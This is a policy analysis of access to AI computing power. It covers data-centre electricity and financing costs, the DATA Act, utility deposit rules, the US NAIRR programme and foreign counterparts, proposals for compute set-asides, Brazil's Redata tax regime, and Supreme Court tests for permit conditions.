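Electricity is therefore about 7% of the total. The other $7.9 billion goes mostly to chips, networking equipment and buildings. If the electricity price doubled, the site would cost about $9.1 billion a year and each token would cost about 7% more to produce. The price of a model like Kimi K2.6, which sold for $4 per million output tokens, would rise to $4.28 if the provider made no profit and passed on the whole increase, and by less otherwise.

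The yearly cost depends far more on how long the hardware lasts than on the power bill. Epoch AI calculates that it would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years. That adds $4.5 billion, more than seven times what doubling the power bill would add.

Borrowing costs can also outweigh the price of power. The yearly payment on a loan is:

loan × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

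A company that borrows $10 billion for chips over five years pays about $2.37 billion a year at 6% interest and $2.77 billion at 12%. These rates are illustrative, but they show how a start-up that borrows at a higher rate than a hyperscaler could pay 17% more for identical chips. Because chips are the largest cost, this is a bigger disadvantage than a doubled power bill, and it would exist without any tariff.

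### What a six-month delay costs

A builder that waits for power loses the income it could have earned from running chips. SemiAnalysis gives three figures for the yearly income from a gigawatt of computing power, depending on how the owner uses it.

| Use of the site | Yearly revenue | Revenue lost in six months | Equivalent in extra cost from a doubled power bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips at $3 an hour | $12 billion | $6 billion | 10 years |
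| Renting out scarce capacity that is both large and available soon | Up to $50 billion | Up to $25 billion | Up to 42 years |
| Selling tokens from a leading developer's models | Over $100 billion | Over $50 billion | Over 84 years |

The figure in the last row comes from a model and may be too high. Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. That equals $50 billion per gigawatt, half the figure in the last row.

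Lost revenue also overstates the loss if a builder hasn't bought its chips yet, because it doesn't have to pay for them during the delay. At the ordinary rental price, the site would earn $12 billion a year and cost $8.5 billion, so a six-month delay would lose about $1.75 billion in profit, which still equals three years of doubled power bills. If the chips have already arrived and sit idle, the loss is much closer to the full $6 billion in revenue.

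Time therefore matters more to builders than the price of electricity. It is worth most to the companies that can sell tokens from the best models, so they can outbid others whenever a government or utility offers speed for money. Pennsylvania offers faster permits to data centres that pay the full cost of the transmission upgrades they need, according to the Third Way memo *No Free Ride* (Schmidt, 2026). Projects must also create at least 200 construction jobs, and at least 50 new jobs within four years. These standards may be a better deal for communities, as Schmidt says, but they would exclude a small data centre with 20 employees even if it paid for every upgrade.

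### The DATA Act of 2026

Senator Tom Cotton's Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives (DATA) Act would let companies avoid the utility altogether. It is separate from Senator Warner's similarly named disclosure bill. According to Foley Hoag's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*, Cotton's bill would create a category of "consumer-regulated" electric utilities and exempt them from federal rules on prices, reliability, grid connections and regional planning.

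To qualify for the exemption, the power system must serve only new customers' demand that no retail supplier has served before, and it must be physically separate from the grid. If it connects, even for backup, it loses the exemption immediately. State and local permits still apply, so a county could refuse the power plant or the data centre.

Under the law, the data centre would pay the full cost of such a system, including spare generators in case one breaks down, so none of it would reach other customers' bills. The Buckeye Institute, which considers a shared grid more efficient than isolated generators, puts electricity from small on-site gas turbines at $67 to $112 per megawatt-hour, compared with $39 to $56 from large gas plants. The large-plant figures exclude the cost of delivering power over the grid. At those on-site prices, power for Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site would cost $475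 million to $794 million a year, compared with $591 million from the grid.

If backup equipment doubled the top figure to about $1.6 billion, the site would cost about $1 billion a year more than it would on grid power, or 12% of its total cost. A company that could open six months earlier and sell tokens from a leading model would recover the extra cost quickly, but one that rented out chips at $3 an hour would need a much longer head start.

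It is uncertain how much time a company would save by generating its own power. The Buckeye Institute says an on-site turbine can start up within 12 to 18 months, while a grid connection can take four to five years. But the study it cites for the longer wait covers power plants joining the grid, not customers. Turbines are also scarce, and SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027. Companies that can pay for turbines years in advance will probably get them first.

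The bill would therefore be most useful to hyperscalers, leading AI developers and well-funded energy companies. A smaller cloud company might benefit as a tenant, since the definition appears to allow one off-grid system to serve several new customers. A university or hospital could rarely use it for a computing centre on its existing campus, because the centre could not use the campus's grid connection, even as a backup.

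### Making room for smaller builders

The simplest fix is to exempt small sites. Pennsylvania's model tariff, which the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026) issued in May as guidance to utilities, applies to customers above 50 MW individually or 100 MW in aggregate. Ohio's threshold is lower, at 25 MW, but a site of that size could still run roughly 17,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's current computing power per megawatt. Few universities could afford a cluster that large, so most would never need to provide a deposit themselves.

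A higher threshold exempts more data centres from the rules. Consumer advocates in the Ohio case warned that data centres just under 50 MW could reserve far more power than they needed without any long-term commitment. A developer could also split a campus into smaller projects to stay under the threshold, so AEP Ohio combines the demand of facilities at one location and of companies with a common owner.

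Regulators can also change when developers pay. The Data Center Coalition proposes that large deposits start only when the utility begins spending heavily on a project, and shrink as the customer pays its bills. This would help builders that have a sound plan but no tenants yet. Other customers would still be protected as long as the deposit kept pace with the utility's spending.

Another option is to let customers pass on capacity they can't use. AEP Ohio's customers can ask it to transfer up to 25% of their capacity to another data centre, but they can't sell it for a profit. The technology companies' settlement would have allowed 50%, but the commission rejected that, partly because it might have created an illegal market in grid capacity. A larger allowance would make a long contract less risky for a small firm, but it might encourage speculators to reserve power for resale.

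Smaller builders could pool their deposits. In the earlier example, ten companies planning a 50 MW site apiece would each owe $17.4 million in collateral. A shared fund large enough to cover two failures would need only about $3.5 million from each. The fund could fall short, though, because data centres may fail together if demand for AI falls. The Ohio commission gave that industry-wide risk as one reason for treating data centres differently from factories. Surety bonds, in which an insurer guarantees payment for a fee, spread the risk more widely, but the insurer would probably charge a start-up more.

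Public institutions could get easier terms. AEP Ohio told the commission that it already has separate customer classes for schools, churches and county fairs, so a class for public computing centres would have a precedent. If the state co-signed a university's contract, the university might not need to set aside cash, but taxpayers would cover the loss if the university closed the centre early. But most public-interest users will rent computing power instead of building a data centre, and easier terms for universities would not help them if deposits kept smaller cloud companies out of the market.

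## What do public computing programmes provide today?

Public computing programmes give researchers enough compute to test AI models, adapt them and train small ones, but rarely enough to train models close to the most capable. They are also tiny by commercial standards. The main AI chips on the government-funded machines in the leading American programme have about 0.2% of the computing power at Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Because the programmes mostly support research and teaching, they do little for a hospital or public agency that wants to use AI in its everyday work.

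### How NAIRR works

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply through one website for time on government-funded supercomputers, credits to spend with cloud companies, access to commercial models, or datasets. NSF works with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, charities and other organisations.

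The agencies contribute supercomputer time, data and staff expertise. Companies donate products and services instead of money:

| Donor | What it pledged |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million of support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits, with access to leading models |
| Voltage Park, a small cloud company | One million chip-hours |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million of model access, part of it for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
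| Anthropic | Access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change |
| Vocareum, an education company | $2.4 million of teaching software and cloud services for 20,000 students |

Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) says the company's million hours are on H100s. That is equivalent to 114 chips running for a year, and is worth about $2.7 million at October's rental price. The chips at New Carlisle do the same work in about 73 minutes.

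Many projects depend on resources donated by companies. By the end of March 2025, 172 projects were using company resources and 266 were using government resources, with some using both, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025).

### Who can apply, and how NAIRR decides

NAIRR applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, usually a university or nonprofit, and their project or course must involve AI. Most resources don't require US citizenship. Researchers must make their results openly available, and NAIRR publishes their names and what they received. Some companies may also qualify. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells grant-writing software, also lists state, local and tribal agencies as eligible, as well as start-ups with federal grants.

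Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe how a full research request proceeds:

1. The applicant submits a proposal of up to three pages, including an estimate of the chip-hours, storage or tokens the project needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess it in a monthly round. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's priorities, whether the team is ready and experienced enough, whether the method is feasible, and whether the estimate is justified.
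3. A committee with a representative from every resource provider matches the successful projects to machines or credits, and may reduce the amount. Applicants who want only government resources can ask to keep their proposal hidden from the companies.
4. NAIRR announces its decision within three months, and getting access takes another one to three weeks. The team then has 12 months to use the award.

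A newcomer can ask for a smaller start-up award instead, which gives up to three months of access to one resource. NAIRR decides on these requests within two weeks.

By April 2025, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. This is just under 60%, though some of the other requests may still have been awaiting a decision. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 NAIRR had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

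### What an award buys

The best guide to the size of an ordinary award is the set of sample requests in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a training course for applicants. One sample, rated excellent, is for enough compute to train a scientific model 200 times with different settings. Each run takes about 500 hours on an A100, the chip that preceded the H100. The requesting team expects an H100 to be about twice as fast, so the project needs about 50,000 H100-hours. That is enough to run six H100s for a year and would cost $137,000 to rent at October's price.

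This is generous for a university laboratory, but far too little to train a leading model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, so the award provides:

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations

The award would comfortably cover fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished open-weight model further on their own data. It would fall well short of training Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. A bill now before the US House would define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is over 500 times the computing power the award provides.

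Some researchers only need to use a model that someone else runs. Another sample request, also rated excellent, asks for $16,000 to add GPT-4o to a public data website with about a million monthly users. The team expected to use 50 million input and 75 million output tokens a month. Michael and Middelkoop tell applicants to show their calculations, though this request puts the monthly bill at $1,335 when it should be $1,375 at the prices given.

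A third sample shows what reviewers object to. The team asked for 18,000 hours on nodes with four A100s each, or 72,000 chip-hours, but the earlier experiments it cited had each used about 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and it didn't explain how many experiments it would run. The request would have occupied all 48 A100s that NAIRR offers on that machine for two months.

### How much computing power there is

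The often-cited figure of about 5,000 H100-equivalents for NAIRR's total is out of date. It comes from *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One government supercomputer, Summit, made up 87.5% of that total and was due to close in October 2024. Without Summit, the total was about 600. Nagar and Eaves still used the figure of 5,000 in August 2025, and Granted repeated the underlying number in September 2026, attributing it to NSF.

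NAIRR has added newer machines since. The government-funded systems that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 have 1,360 H100-class chips and about 900 A100s. Counting each A100 as half an H100 gives about 1,800 H100-equivalents. This total leaves out several hundred older chips, some specialised processors and everything companies donate, but it counts in full some machines that are shared with other scientists.

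A much larger public machine, Horizon, opened at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in summer 2026. It has 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in operation, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). The US Energy Department agreed with Nvidia and Oracle in October 2025 to build two larger machines, Equinox with 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025).

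Epoch AI's estimates of the world's chips imply that one Blackwell chip is worth roughly 2.4 H100s, which allows a comparison in one unit:

| Computers | H100-equivalents | Share of New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot in early 2024, mostly Summit | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| H100s and A100s on NAIRR's government-funded machines, January 2026 | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| Horizon, July 2026 | 9,400 | 1.1% |
| Equinox, planned | 24,000 | 3% |
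| Solstice, planned | 235,000 | 29% |
| Amazon's New Carlisle campus, October 2026 | 818,000 | 100% |

The gap in electricity is similar. TACC built a data centre for Horizon with a capacity of 15 to 20 MW, less than 2% of the power that New Carlisle's computing hardware can draw.

If a single team had all of Horizon's AI chips and ran them at 40% of their rated speed, it could reach 10^26 operations in about ten months. No team can do this under the current rules, because TACC is offering its first large awards for only six months and has to divide the machine among several projects. Training a very large model there is therefore limited partly by the policy of sharing the machine. A government that wanted one public frontier model could give most of the machine to one consortium, but hundreds of smaller projects would lose their computing time.

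### The new operations centre

The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it going, and in September announced a NAIRR Operations Center to turn it into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the new center with TACC. Bruch, writing for the San Diego centre, confirms the reported $35 million award and adds that it covers five years, an average of $7 million a year.

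The centre's job is to run the website, coordinate the agencies and companies that provide resources, and train and support users. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), barred it from using the award to acquire or run research hardware. The centre also can't hold the competitions that decide which new machines receive funding.

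Granted defends this choice by arguing that the number of chips was never the main problem, and that a researcher at a small university had no obvious place to apply and nobody to ask when a job failed. That is a real problem, but NSF's review of the first year also found high demand for computing at many scales. A better website will help more people apply, but it will not give NAIRR more computing time to award.

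NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five, depending on NSF's priorities and budget, so the centre isn't permanent either, despite Granted's headline. A related NSF programme, ACCESS, shares university supercomputers among scientists in all fields and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its current funding ends in 2027, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

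### What Congress could make permanent

The NAIRR pilot grew out of an executive order by President Biden and continued after President Trump revoked the order, but a future NSF director could still end it. The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR harder to close by requiring NSF to maintain it. The bill would also require NSF to choose an organisation outside government to operate it. Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the bill on 29 April 2026, following a House version in 2025. According to *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*, from the engineering society ASME, a House committee had scheduled a vote on its version and the Senate committee expected to take up the bill within weeks.

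Section 423 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would do much the same in more detail. As of 2 June, the bill was an unnumbered discussion draft sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It also covers the regulation of frontier developers and federal control over state AI laws, so NAIRR's place in law could depend on a much more contentious debate.

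Under section 423, NSF would have a year to establish NAIRR, with an office of at least three full-time staff to oversee it. The main provisions on access are:

- **Who could apply:** researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and young companies. A company would qualify if it was less than seven years old and had fewer than 500 employees.
- **What they would pay:** NAIRR would have to offer some access for free, but could charge for more. Fees could differ between universities and companies.
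- **Who would come first:** a "significant percentage" of the computing time would go to projects on AI safety and security or other topics in the public interest. These projects would also have priority when demand exceeded supply.

The last provision combines a set-aside with priority access, but it applies only to NAIRR's own resources and doesn't specify a percentage, so NSF could satisfy it with a share of any size. State and local agencies aren't on the list of eligible organisations, though NSF and the White House science office could add them. The section also has no equivalent of the pilot's rule that researchers must share their results.

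The biggest gap is funding. Section 423 would let NAIRR accept private donations and let federal agencies contribute resources, but it would require neither and doesn't authorise any specific sum. It would therefore make the institution permanent without guaranteeing any computing power. A legal mandate might help NAIRR ask Congress for funds, but an unfunded programme would not help researchers in the meantime.

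### Programmes built differently

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) awards time on a national computing service in set amounts. The *AIRR Gateway route* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, offers smaller awards for testing software or preparing a larger application. UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route*, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered much more time. Both routes allow industrial research and product development.

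| Award | Chip-hours | Number of chips this keeps busy | Value at October's H100 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR sample request | 50,000 over 12 months | 6 | $137,000 |
| UK Gateway, maximum | 10,000 over 3 months | 5 | $27,000 |
| UK Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 over 6 months | 11 to 34 | $137,000 to $411,000 |

The dollar values are approximate because they assume that a British chip-hour is worth as much as an H100-hour, but the awards are clearly similar in magnitude. A British Innovator team has more chips at once and can finish a training run sooner, while the American team has more time to decide what to do with the results. Even the largest of these awards supplies less than 1% of 10^26 operations.

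The European Union's EuroHPC programme, which shares supercomputers across countries, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Nagar and Eaves. Researchers use the machines for free, and companies can join if they publish their results. A newer initiative, AI Factories, combines supercomputers with support for start-ups and industries such as health and manufacturing. The EU planned to have 15 of these centres by 2026 and to buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI. This approach gives Europe a more dependable supply of computing power than donations would, but businesses and researchers compete for the same machines.

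American states have mostly tried consortia. Under New York's Empire AI, the state's leading universities share a computing centre for research on responsible AI. Nagar and Eaves found few public details about how it works. California's proposed equivalent, CalCompute, is further behind. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, only set up a group to plan it. NSF now wants to support more regional groups through its AI Infrastructure Hubs. According to Granted, the programme will make about ten awards totalling roughly $100 million, with proposals due in November 2026. The federal money pays for coordination and training, and members must supply the computers.

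A consortium suits a large university that can contribute money or staff. A small college may be left out unless its state has a well-run consortium that reserves computing time for members that contribute little.

Governments can also organise a market for computing instead of running their own machines. India has been building an online marketplace where researchers, students and entrepreneurs can find cloud computing, though Nagar and Eaves considered it to be at an early stage in 2025. China treats computing more like a utility, with researchers paying to use a national network of data centres and supercomputers. Both approaches can include businesses and public agencies that have no research proposal to submit. But users who have to pay will still struggle when prices are high, unless the government subsidises their use.

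### Why should taxpayers pay for compute?

The economic case for public computing programmes rests on research whose benefits nobody can keep to themselves. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can be excluded from it, and published scientific findings fit this description well. Suppose $100,000 of computing time would produce a better way to read medical scans, saving 100 hospitals $5,000 each. The total benefit would be $500,000, five times the cost, but no single hospital would spend $100,000 to save $5,000. A company might not pay either if it couldn't charge the hospitals for a published method.

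Universities have always needed public money for this kind of work, and Nagar and Eaves argue that compute is now essential to it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. This gap matters most for research that companies have little reason to do or publish, such as independent tests of their models.

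The argument justifies paying for research, but it doesn't show that a government should own the computers rather than give scientists cash to rent them. Cash is more flexible, especially for a short project, but owning can be cheaper for steady use. The facility that houses Horizon has total funding of about $457 million, enough to rent about 19,000 H100s for a year at October's price. Horizon's AI chips are equivalent to about half that many H100s, so owning them breaks even after about two years, before counting electricity and staff. The facility also includes a million conventional processor cores and a large data store, which make the purchase better value, though a fall in rental prices would make it worse value.

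The case for free computing time is also weaker for start-ups than for universities, because a successful start-up can sell what it makes. Nagar and Eaves point out that American start-ups can often raise private money. Requiring companies to publish their results, as EuroHPC does, gives the public something in return. Without such a rule, free computing time for a company is an ordinary business subsidy, which may still be worthwhile but needs a different justification.

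### Ageing chips, donors and committees

Critics reasonably argue that public supercomputers are built too slowly to keep pace with AI. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. NSF made the award for the facility that houses Horizon in July 2024, and the system's AI chips were running two years later. At that rate of doubling, training compute would have grown about 28-fold while TACC was building the system.

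Public programmes won't keep up with the newest chips, but most of their users don't need them. In January 2026 NAIRR was still offering 472 V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. A student learning to train a model can use older hardware, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that some computing research still has modest requirements. Programmes can also supplement their own machines with rented chips for projects that need the latest generation.

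Dependence on donors is harder to defend. Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause" in January 2026, and all three had also been on pause in September 2025. The Nvidia service accounted for $24 million of the company's $30 million pledge. Nvidia may since have resumed its donation, because Granted described it in September 2026 as offering selected teams at least four of its servers for a month. Researchers who had planned to use these services still had to wait or go elsewhere. Pledges in dollars also buy less when rental prices for computing rise, as they did in early 2026. Donors can also choose which research to support, as Anthropic did with climate research.

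Antypas, who headed the NSF office in charge of NAIRR, considered the partnership with companies very advantageous because it offers a much wider choice than public machines alone. This is especially true of closed models, since no public supercomputer can run Claude without Anthropic's agreement. Donations therefore work well as an addition to a publicly funded base. A government that wants reliable commercial capacity has to buy it or require companies to reserve some.

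Committee review can keep a NAIRR applicant waiting almost four months for full access, while a company with a credit card can rent a chip the same day. Antypas listed faster and more interactive access among the lessons of the first year, and the two-week start-up awards have since met part of that need. Britain let successful Innovator applicants start between one and two months after the deadline. Some review is still worth the delay because scarce computing time is easy to waste, as the unexplained request for 72,000 chip-hours shows, but spending three months on a request for $16,000 of tokens makes less sense.

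Review can also favour people who already have access to computing. NAIRR's reviewers look for experience with similar methods and at a similar scale, which is hard to get without that access. Newcomers can use a start-up award to gain this experience, but only if they know about it and have someone to help. NAIRR expects teachers who receive computing time for a course to provide most of the technical support themselves, so a small college without a computing specialist could win an award and struggle to use it.

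## Could data centres be required to reserve capacity for public-interest users?

Governments could require data centres to reserve capacity for public-interest users, but in the United States they would probably have to offer something in return, such as public land, a tax break or money. An ordinary land-use permit is a weak basis for such a rule because the Supreme Court requires permit conditions to relate to the harm a project causes. Brazil has come closest to a working example. Its September 2026 law gives data centres a tax break if they direct a tenth of their output to Brazilian customers, research institutions or the government, but it still lacks detailed rules.

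### Four ways to share private compute

A set-aside gives public-interest users a fixed share of a site's compute, whatever happens to prices. The owner loses the income from that share, and the users must be able to run their own software on the chips.

Priority access places little burden on the owner while there is spare capacity. It becomes valuable in a shortage, but only if the owner still has capacity to allocate. Amazon built its New Carlisle campus for one customer, so a university with first priority there would still get no capacity.

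Discounted access to AI models would be enough for many hospitals and public agencies, but not for researchers who want to examine how a model works internally. The duty to offer the discount would have to fall on the company that runs the model, which often isn't the company that owns the data centre.

A fee can apply even to a developer that controls no chips. The government collects the money and uses it to rent or build compute for public use. Similarly, a 1996 law requires American phone companies to contribute to a fund that gives schools and libraries discounts of 20 to 90% on internet access. The Supreme Court upheld the funding arrangement in 2025. The United States has no such fund for compute.

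| Arrangement | Closest real example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Brazil's 10% rule for data centres that take a tax break | Law signed, detailed rules unpublished |
| Priority access | The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for NAIRR's own resources | Proposed |
| Discounted model use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's donations to NAIRR | In use, but voluntary |
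| Fee | Brazil's requirement to spend 2% of the value of tax-free equipment on research and development | Law signed, detailed rules unpublished |

### What 5% of one site would provide

Suppose a data centre draws 100 MW from the grid and fills its halls with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip needs about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the site holds about 45,000. A 5% set-aside would then provide:

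45,000 × 0.05 = 2,250 chips

2,250 × 8,760 hours = 19.7 million chip-hours a year

Repairs and maintenance would reduce this somewhat. If each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.4 H100s, the share equals 5,400 H100s, or three times the number of H100s and A100s on NAIRR's government-funded machines in January 2026. It could support more than 900 projects the size of NAIRR's sample request. A single team using the whole share would need about 18 months to reach 10^26 operations, so even a generous set-aside at one site of this size would not quickly produce a public frontier model.

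The cost depends on how one values the chips' time.

| Basis for valuing the 5% share | Value per year |
|---|---|
| The owner's cost, using Epoch AI's model of a hyperscaler's site | $37 million |
| Rent at $3 per chip-hour | $59 million |
| Rent at $5.27, Anthropic's original rate at Colossus | $104 million |
| Rent at $9.52, the estimated B200 price in late November | $188 million |

At $3 an hour, the whole site would earn about $1.18 billion a year and cost $746 million to run. Giving away 5% of its compute would cut the owner's profit by 14%. If public-interest users paid the running cost, the cut would be only 5%, but some of those users could no longer afford the service.

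The gap between cost and market price matters most if owners can pay a fee instead of setting aside capacity. If the government set the fee at $37 million, owners would choose to pay it in a shortage and keep the chips. At the November B200 price, that money would rent only a fifth of the chip-hours the set-aside would have provided. Tying the fee to current rental prices would avoid this but make the fee harder for owners to budget for.

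A set-aside also doesn't increase the supply of chips. In a tight market, the 2,250 reserved chips would be unavailable to someone else who wanted to rent them, perhaps a start-up. The case for a set-aside therefore depends on public-interest work being worth more to society than whatever the highest bidder would have done with them.

### The terms that decide what a share is worth

Eligibility can depend on the type of organisation or the purpose of the work. A rule based on organisation type is simple, but it would admit a university laboratory that does private work for a drug company. A rule based on purpose would admit more of the groups that Nagar and Eaves describe as creating public goods, such as the nonprofit behind Wikipedia and start-ups that write open-source software. A government could ask these users to publish their results, but that test makes no sense for a hospital's everyday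 work. The government would probably need one pool of capacity for research, with expert review, and another for public services, with a quick check of who is applying.

Someone other than the data centre's owner should choose who uses the reserved capacity, since an owner has an incentive to pick future customers. The new NAIRR Operations Center could take applications, and a single allocating body could combine small shares from many sites. That body would also need the power to hear complaints when an owner turned a user away.

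Under a rule that specified only the number of chips, an owner with several generations of hardware could comply by handing over its oldest. If the 2,250 chips in the example were H100s, they would provide only 42% of the computing power. The rule could instead require the same percentage of every generation. It should also require the chips to be close together on a fast network, because a large training run can't use chips scattered in small groups across a site. Even modern chips may not suit every user, because a laboratory whose software runs on Nvidia hardware would have to adapt it for Amazon's Trainium.

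Interruptible access costs the owner much less than guaranteed access. The owner lends out capacity when it is idle, mostly at night, and takes it back when paying customers need it. This works well for training, since a team can save its progress and continue later, but badly for applications that must respond immediately.

American satellite television has a rule for when public-interest users don't turn up to use reserved capacity. A 1992 law requires satellite providers to reserve 4 to 7% of their channel capacity for noncommercial educational programmes, and the regulator chose 4%. Providers may use the reserved channels for anything else until an educational broadcaster needs them, and may charge that broadcaster no more than half of the direct cost of providing the channel. A compute rule could copy both terms, with a notice period so that the owner has time to move its other work.

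Users may also be tempted to resell free or cheap compute when market prices are high. A ban on resale is easy to write but harder to enforce against a "research partnership" in which a company does most of the work. Allocating compute to named users and letting them return unused hours without penalty would help.

The allocating body would also have to screen for misuse, because a company that rents out chips may see little of what its customers run on them. It could check applicants' identities and require them to declare large training runs in advance, without reading private data such as a hospital's patient records. Data-centre owners would want the right to cut off dangerous users immediately, but if they didn't have to give a reason, they could use security as an excuse to avoid the duty to reserve capacity.

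Audits should count the hours of computing that users received, since an owner can offer capacity on terms nobody can accept, such as a minimum order of 1,000 chips. The AI Now Institute's *Conditions*, a set of proposals for any data centre that receives federal support, would have auditors check a company's claims of compliance against independent records, such as utility invoices. The company would automatically repay part of its support if it fell short. The proposals don't include a compute-sharing condition, but the same approach would work with the logs that record which user had which chips.

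### Brazil's 10% rule

Brazil's special tax regime for data centres, known as Redata, suspends federal taxes on their equipment for five years. The government expects to give up about R$5.2 billion in revenue in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years, according to the Brazilian Senate's account of the law, *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026).

In return, a company must direct at least 10% of the computing and storage it actually supplies with the tax-free equipment to the domestic market, or to research institutions or the government. Its third choice is to spend an extra 10% of the equipment's value on research and development, according to *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, from the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress. The required share falls to 8% in the North, Northeast and Centre-West.

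The rule may do little for public-interest users, because ordinary sales to Brazilian businesses such as banks count towards the 10%. A company with enough local customers meets the condition without giving any computing away. A company that buys $3 billion of tax-free equipment and sells all its computing abroad could pay $300 million for extra research, on top of the $60 million it would owe anyway under the separate 2% requirement. The rule therefore mainly puts pressure on data centres that serve foreign customers.

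An earlier version of the requirement, a temporary measure that the government issued in September 2025, gave companies a stronger reason to help researchers. Free capacity for research institutions or public bodies would have counted more than once towards the 10%, as Mayer Brown's *PM 1,318* (2025) explains. The government never set the multiplier, but at a multiplier of five, a company could have met the whole requirement by donating 2% of its capacity.

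*Regime Especial de Tributação de Data Centers* (Meira and Pillekamp, 2025) reports that the 2025 measure barred a company from exporting the reserved capacity or using it itself, even if nobody in Brazil wanted it. Chips might therefore have stood idle, a waste the final law partly avoids by measuring actual supply. The 2025 measure also required an independent auditor to confirm any free capacity. A company that broke the rules would have lost the tax break on new purchases and had to repay the suspended taxes with interest and a fine. If it didn't fix the problem within 180 days, it would have been removed from the scheme and had to wait two years to reapply. Congress let the measure lapse without a vote.

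Nobody has explained why the share should be 10%. A working group of the Brazilian Computer Society reported in SBC (2026) that it knew of no study behind the bill's numbers. The group wanted audits at least once a year and much of the research money to go to the country's public supercomputing network. Directing the money that way would turn the 2% requirement into a fee that funds public compute, whereas the law lets companies support a much wider range of digital projects.

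Two months after the president signed the law, ministries were still arguing over which energy sources should qualify, including natural gas, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026). Companies can't use the tax break until the government settles this, so there is no evidence yet of which of the three options they will choose.

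### Why a US permit condition could fail

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Since 1987 the Supreme Court has applied this principle to land-use permits in four main cases:

- *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). A state agency would let a family build a larger beach house only if the public could walk across their beach. The agency argued that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Court found no "essential nexus" between that harm and the condition, since a path along the sand doesn't help people on the road to see the water.
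- *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994). An Oregon city told a shop owner who wanted a bigger store to give up land for flood control and a cycle path. The Court accepted that these were connected to the project, but ruled that the city also had to show "rough proportionality" between what it asked for and the harm.
- *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). A Florida agency refused a permit after a landowner declined to pay for restoring wetlands elsewhere. The Court ruled that both tests apply to demands for money, and to permits that an agency refuses because the owner said no.
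- *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024). A California county charged a man $23,420 for traffic improvements when he wanted to put a prefabricated house on his land. The fee came from a general schedule, but the Court ruled that conditions set by a legislature are not exempt from the tests.

Because a government may refuse a permit over a project's harm, it may also ask the owner to repair that harm. But it may not use the threat of refusal to get something unrelated, even when it could lawfully have refused the permit.

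A compute set-aside has trouble meeting the first test. A county can ask a developer to deal with the noise a data centre makes and the water and power it uses. It's much harder to argue that the data centre takes computing time away from the local university, because it adds chips to the market.

The best argument may be about electricity. Suppose the 100 MW site in the earlier example used up the local grid's spare capacity and delayed a university's 2 MW computing centre. The county could reasonably ask the developer to pay for the equipment the university now needed. Demanding 5% of the site's chips, which draw 5 MW and would rent for at least $59 million a year, would go well beyond repairing that harm. Under *Koontz*, a fee in place of the chips would face the same objection.

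Housing law offers supporters of a set-aside a possible way around this. San Jose, California, requires developers of 20 or more homes to sell 15% of them at prices that people on low or moderate incomes can afford. California's highest court upheld the rule in 2015. It treated the rule as a limit on how owners may use their property, similar to price control, and so didn't apply the tests from *Nollan* and *Dolan*. A state could argue that requiring a data centre to sell 5% of its computing time at a discount is much the same. But the San Jose ruling binds only California's courts, and it came before *Sheetz*.

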